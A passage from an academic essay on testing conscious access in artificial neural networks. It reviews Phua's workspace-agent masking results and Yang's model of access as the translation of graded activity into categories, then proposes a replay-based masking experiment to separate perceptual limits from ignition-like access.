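In another experiment, the agent had to remember two cues and report both. It succeeded on 99.5% of trials with four slots, 28.1% with two and 0% with none. Phua also trained a classifier to read a cue from the agent's internal activity. The classifier succeeded when the workspace kept at least a quarter of its capacity, but failed when it had none. Phua compares this sudden loss to ignition, but information about the cues could reach the agent only through the workspace, so removing the workspace would block it with or without a threshold.

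Phua ran a procedure called backward masking, in which a series of distracting stimuli followed a cue that had already entered the workspace. This is not the masking experiment that psychologists use. With four slots, the cue's signal started at about 0.78, stayed positive for four distractors and then fell to about −0.26. With two slots, it started at the same level but was negative by the second distractor. The storage rule explains the difference, because new items fill the empty slots until none is left and then overwrite the first slot.

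Phua varied the number of slots but not the SOA, and measured an internal signal rather than accuracy or confidence. The test therefore produced no psychometric function to compare with the human one. It shows how new items push old ones out of a small memory, which may be part of what a mask does, but it leaves out a mask's effects on early vision.

### From graded activity to categories

Yang proposes a different sign of access. In Yang's model, the brain has one system for continuous quantities, such as position and brightness, and another for discrete symbols, such as words and concepts. Conscious access is the translation of continuous quantities into symbols, together with a reverse translation that ties the symbols back to perception and action. The model describes what access does, and Yang sets aside the question of why access should feel like anything.

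The account predicts that before access, similar images produce similar patterns of brain activity, with gradual differences between them. After access, the patterns should collapse into a few categories, with nearly the same pattern for every image in a category. If researchers morph a 4 into a 9 in ten equal steps, each step should change the activity by a similar amount before access. After access, most steps should change it very little, and one step near the middle should change it a lot.

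An image classifier does something like this. Its readout turns continuous activity into one of a fixed set of labels, and training pushes its later layers towards the same categories. If that were enough for conscious access, every classifier would have it, whether or not it had loops or responded to masks as people do. But a classifier's label is not a symbol in Yang's sense. The network can't combine it with other symbols to reason or plan, and an ordinary classifier has no route from the label back to the image.

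A fair test of the prediction would have to compare trials with the same target, mask and SOA. If the categories appeared in the network's activity only on trials where it could also use the target for several tasks, they would be more than a by-product of training the network to sort images.

### An experiment to separate access from shared limits

A better test would start with a network that already matches the human masking curve and locate the source of its failures. If the target's signal is too weak in the early stages, the network shares a perceptual limit with people. If the early signal is good enough but sometimes doesn't become available to the rest of the network, the problem looks more like a failure of access.

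The network would have recurrent visual stages and four modules that use a digit's identity: one to name the digit, one to compare it with 5, one to match it to a second digit shown later, and one to choose a direction of movement. Training would determine how information travels between the visual stages and the modules, so the design wouldn't dictate the result as it did in Phua's agents. Two other networks would be controls. One would fail only because its first stages blur the target and mask together, and the other would have a built-in workspace.

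The experiment would have five steps.

1. Train the networks on changing sequences of clear digits, blanks and distractors, so that they learn to keep a digit in memory after it disappears. Then freeze the weights.
2. Show a digit for one time step, followed by a mask at different SOAs, and read the answers a fixed number of steps after the mask. Add a little noise to every stage, and adjust the contrast until each network's accuracy matches the human curve.
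3. Choose an SOA near the threshold and record the activity of the first stages on many trials. Replay each recording a hundred times, with new noise only in the later stages and the modules.
4. On every replay, give the resulting activity to all four modules and see which of them succeed.
5. Repeat the masking with a task in which the network has to detect a ring and the digit is irrelevant.

The replays are the most important part. In the control with the perceptual limit, early activity should settle the outcome, so replays of any one recording should succeed almost every time or fail almost every time. If access depends on a later event, about half the replays of some recordings should succeed.

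Comparing the four modules' results on those recordings shows whether the digit becomes available to all of them at once. If each module succeeds half the time and their failures are unrelated, all four will succeed on about 6% of replays and all four will fail on another 6%. If instead one shared event makes the digit available to all four, they will all succeed on about half the replays and all fail on the rest. These figures leave out lucky guesses, which researchers would have to subtract.

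| Measurement | Shared perceptual limit | Local recurrence without broadcast | Access-like dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same early activity, new noise later | Nearly always the same outcome | Modules fail separately | Modules succeed or fail together |
| Digit's signal in the visual stages on failed trials | Weak from the start | Builds up and lasts | Starts normally, then fades |
| Late response when the digit is irrelevant | Follows the strength of the early signal | Remains within the visual stages | Still follows the S-curve |

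A single noisy stage that feeds all four modules could also make them fail together. Researchers would therefore have to check whether that stage has two states and whether its activity outlasts the mask. They could also cut the loops within the stage. If the modules still succeeded and failed together, the cause would be a shared bottleneck rather than ignition.

The theories would differ most on the middle column. If the visual stages built up an organised, lasting representation of the digit but no module could use it, Lamme's theory would suggest that the network had what matters for seeing, while under workspace theory the digit would be unconscious. The experiment could identify such a case but could not show which interpretation is right.

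The noise would need careful adjustment, because too little would make every replay the same and too much would make the modules fail for reasons unrelated to the mask. In Phua's workspace agent, workspace noise with a standard deviation of only 0.04 reduced accuracy from 100% to 75%.

People could do a version of the same tasks. Researchers cannot replay a person's early brain activity, but they could cue the task after the mask so that people could not prepare for it. They could record EEG during these trials and a ring task, and apply Cohen and colleagues' four criteria to both the people and the network. For the network, two of the SOAs would have to lie on the flat part of its curve at each end.
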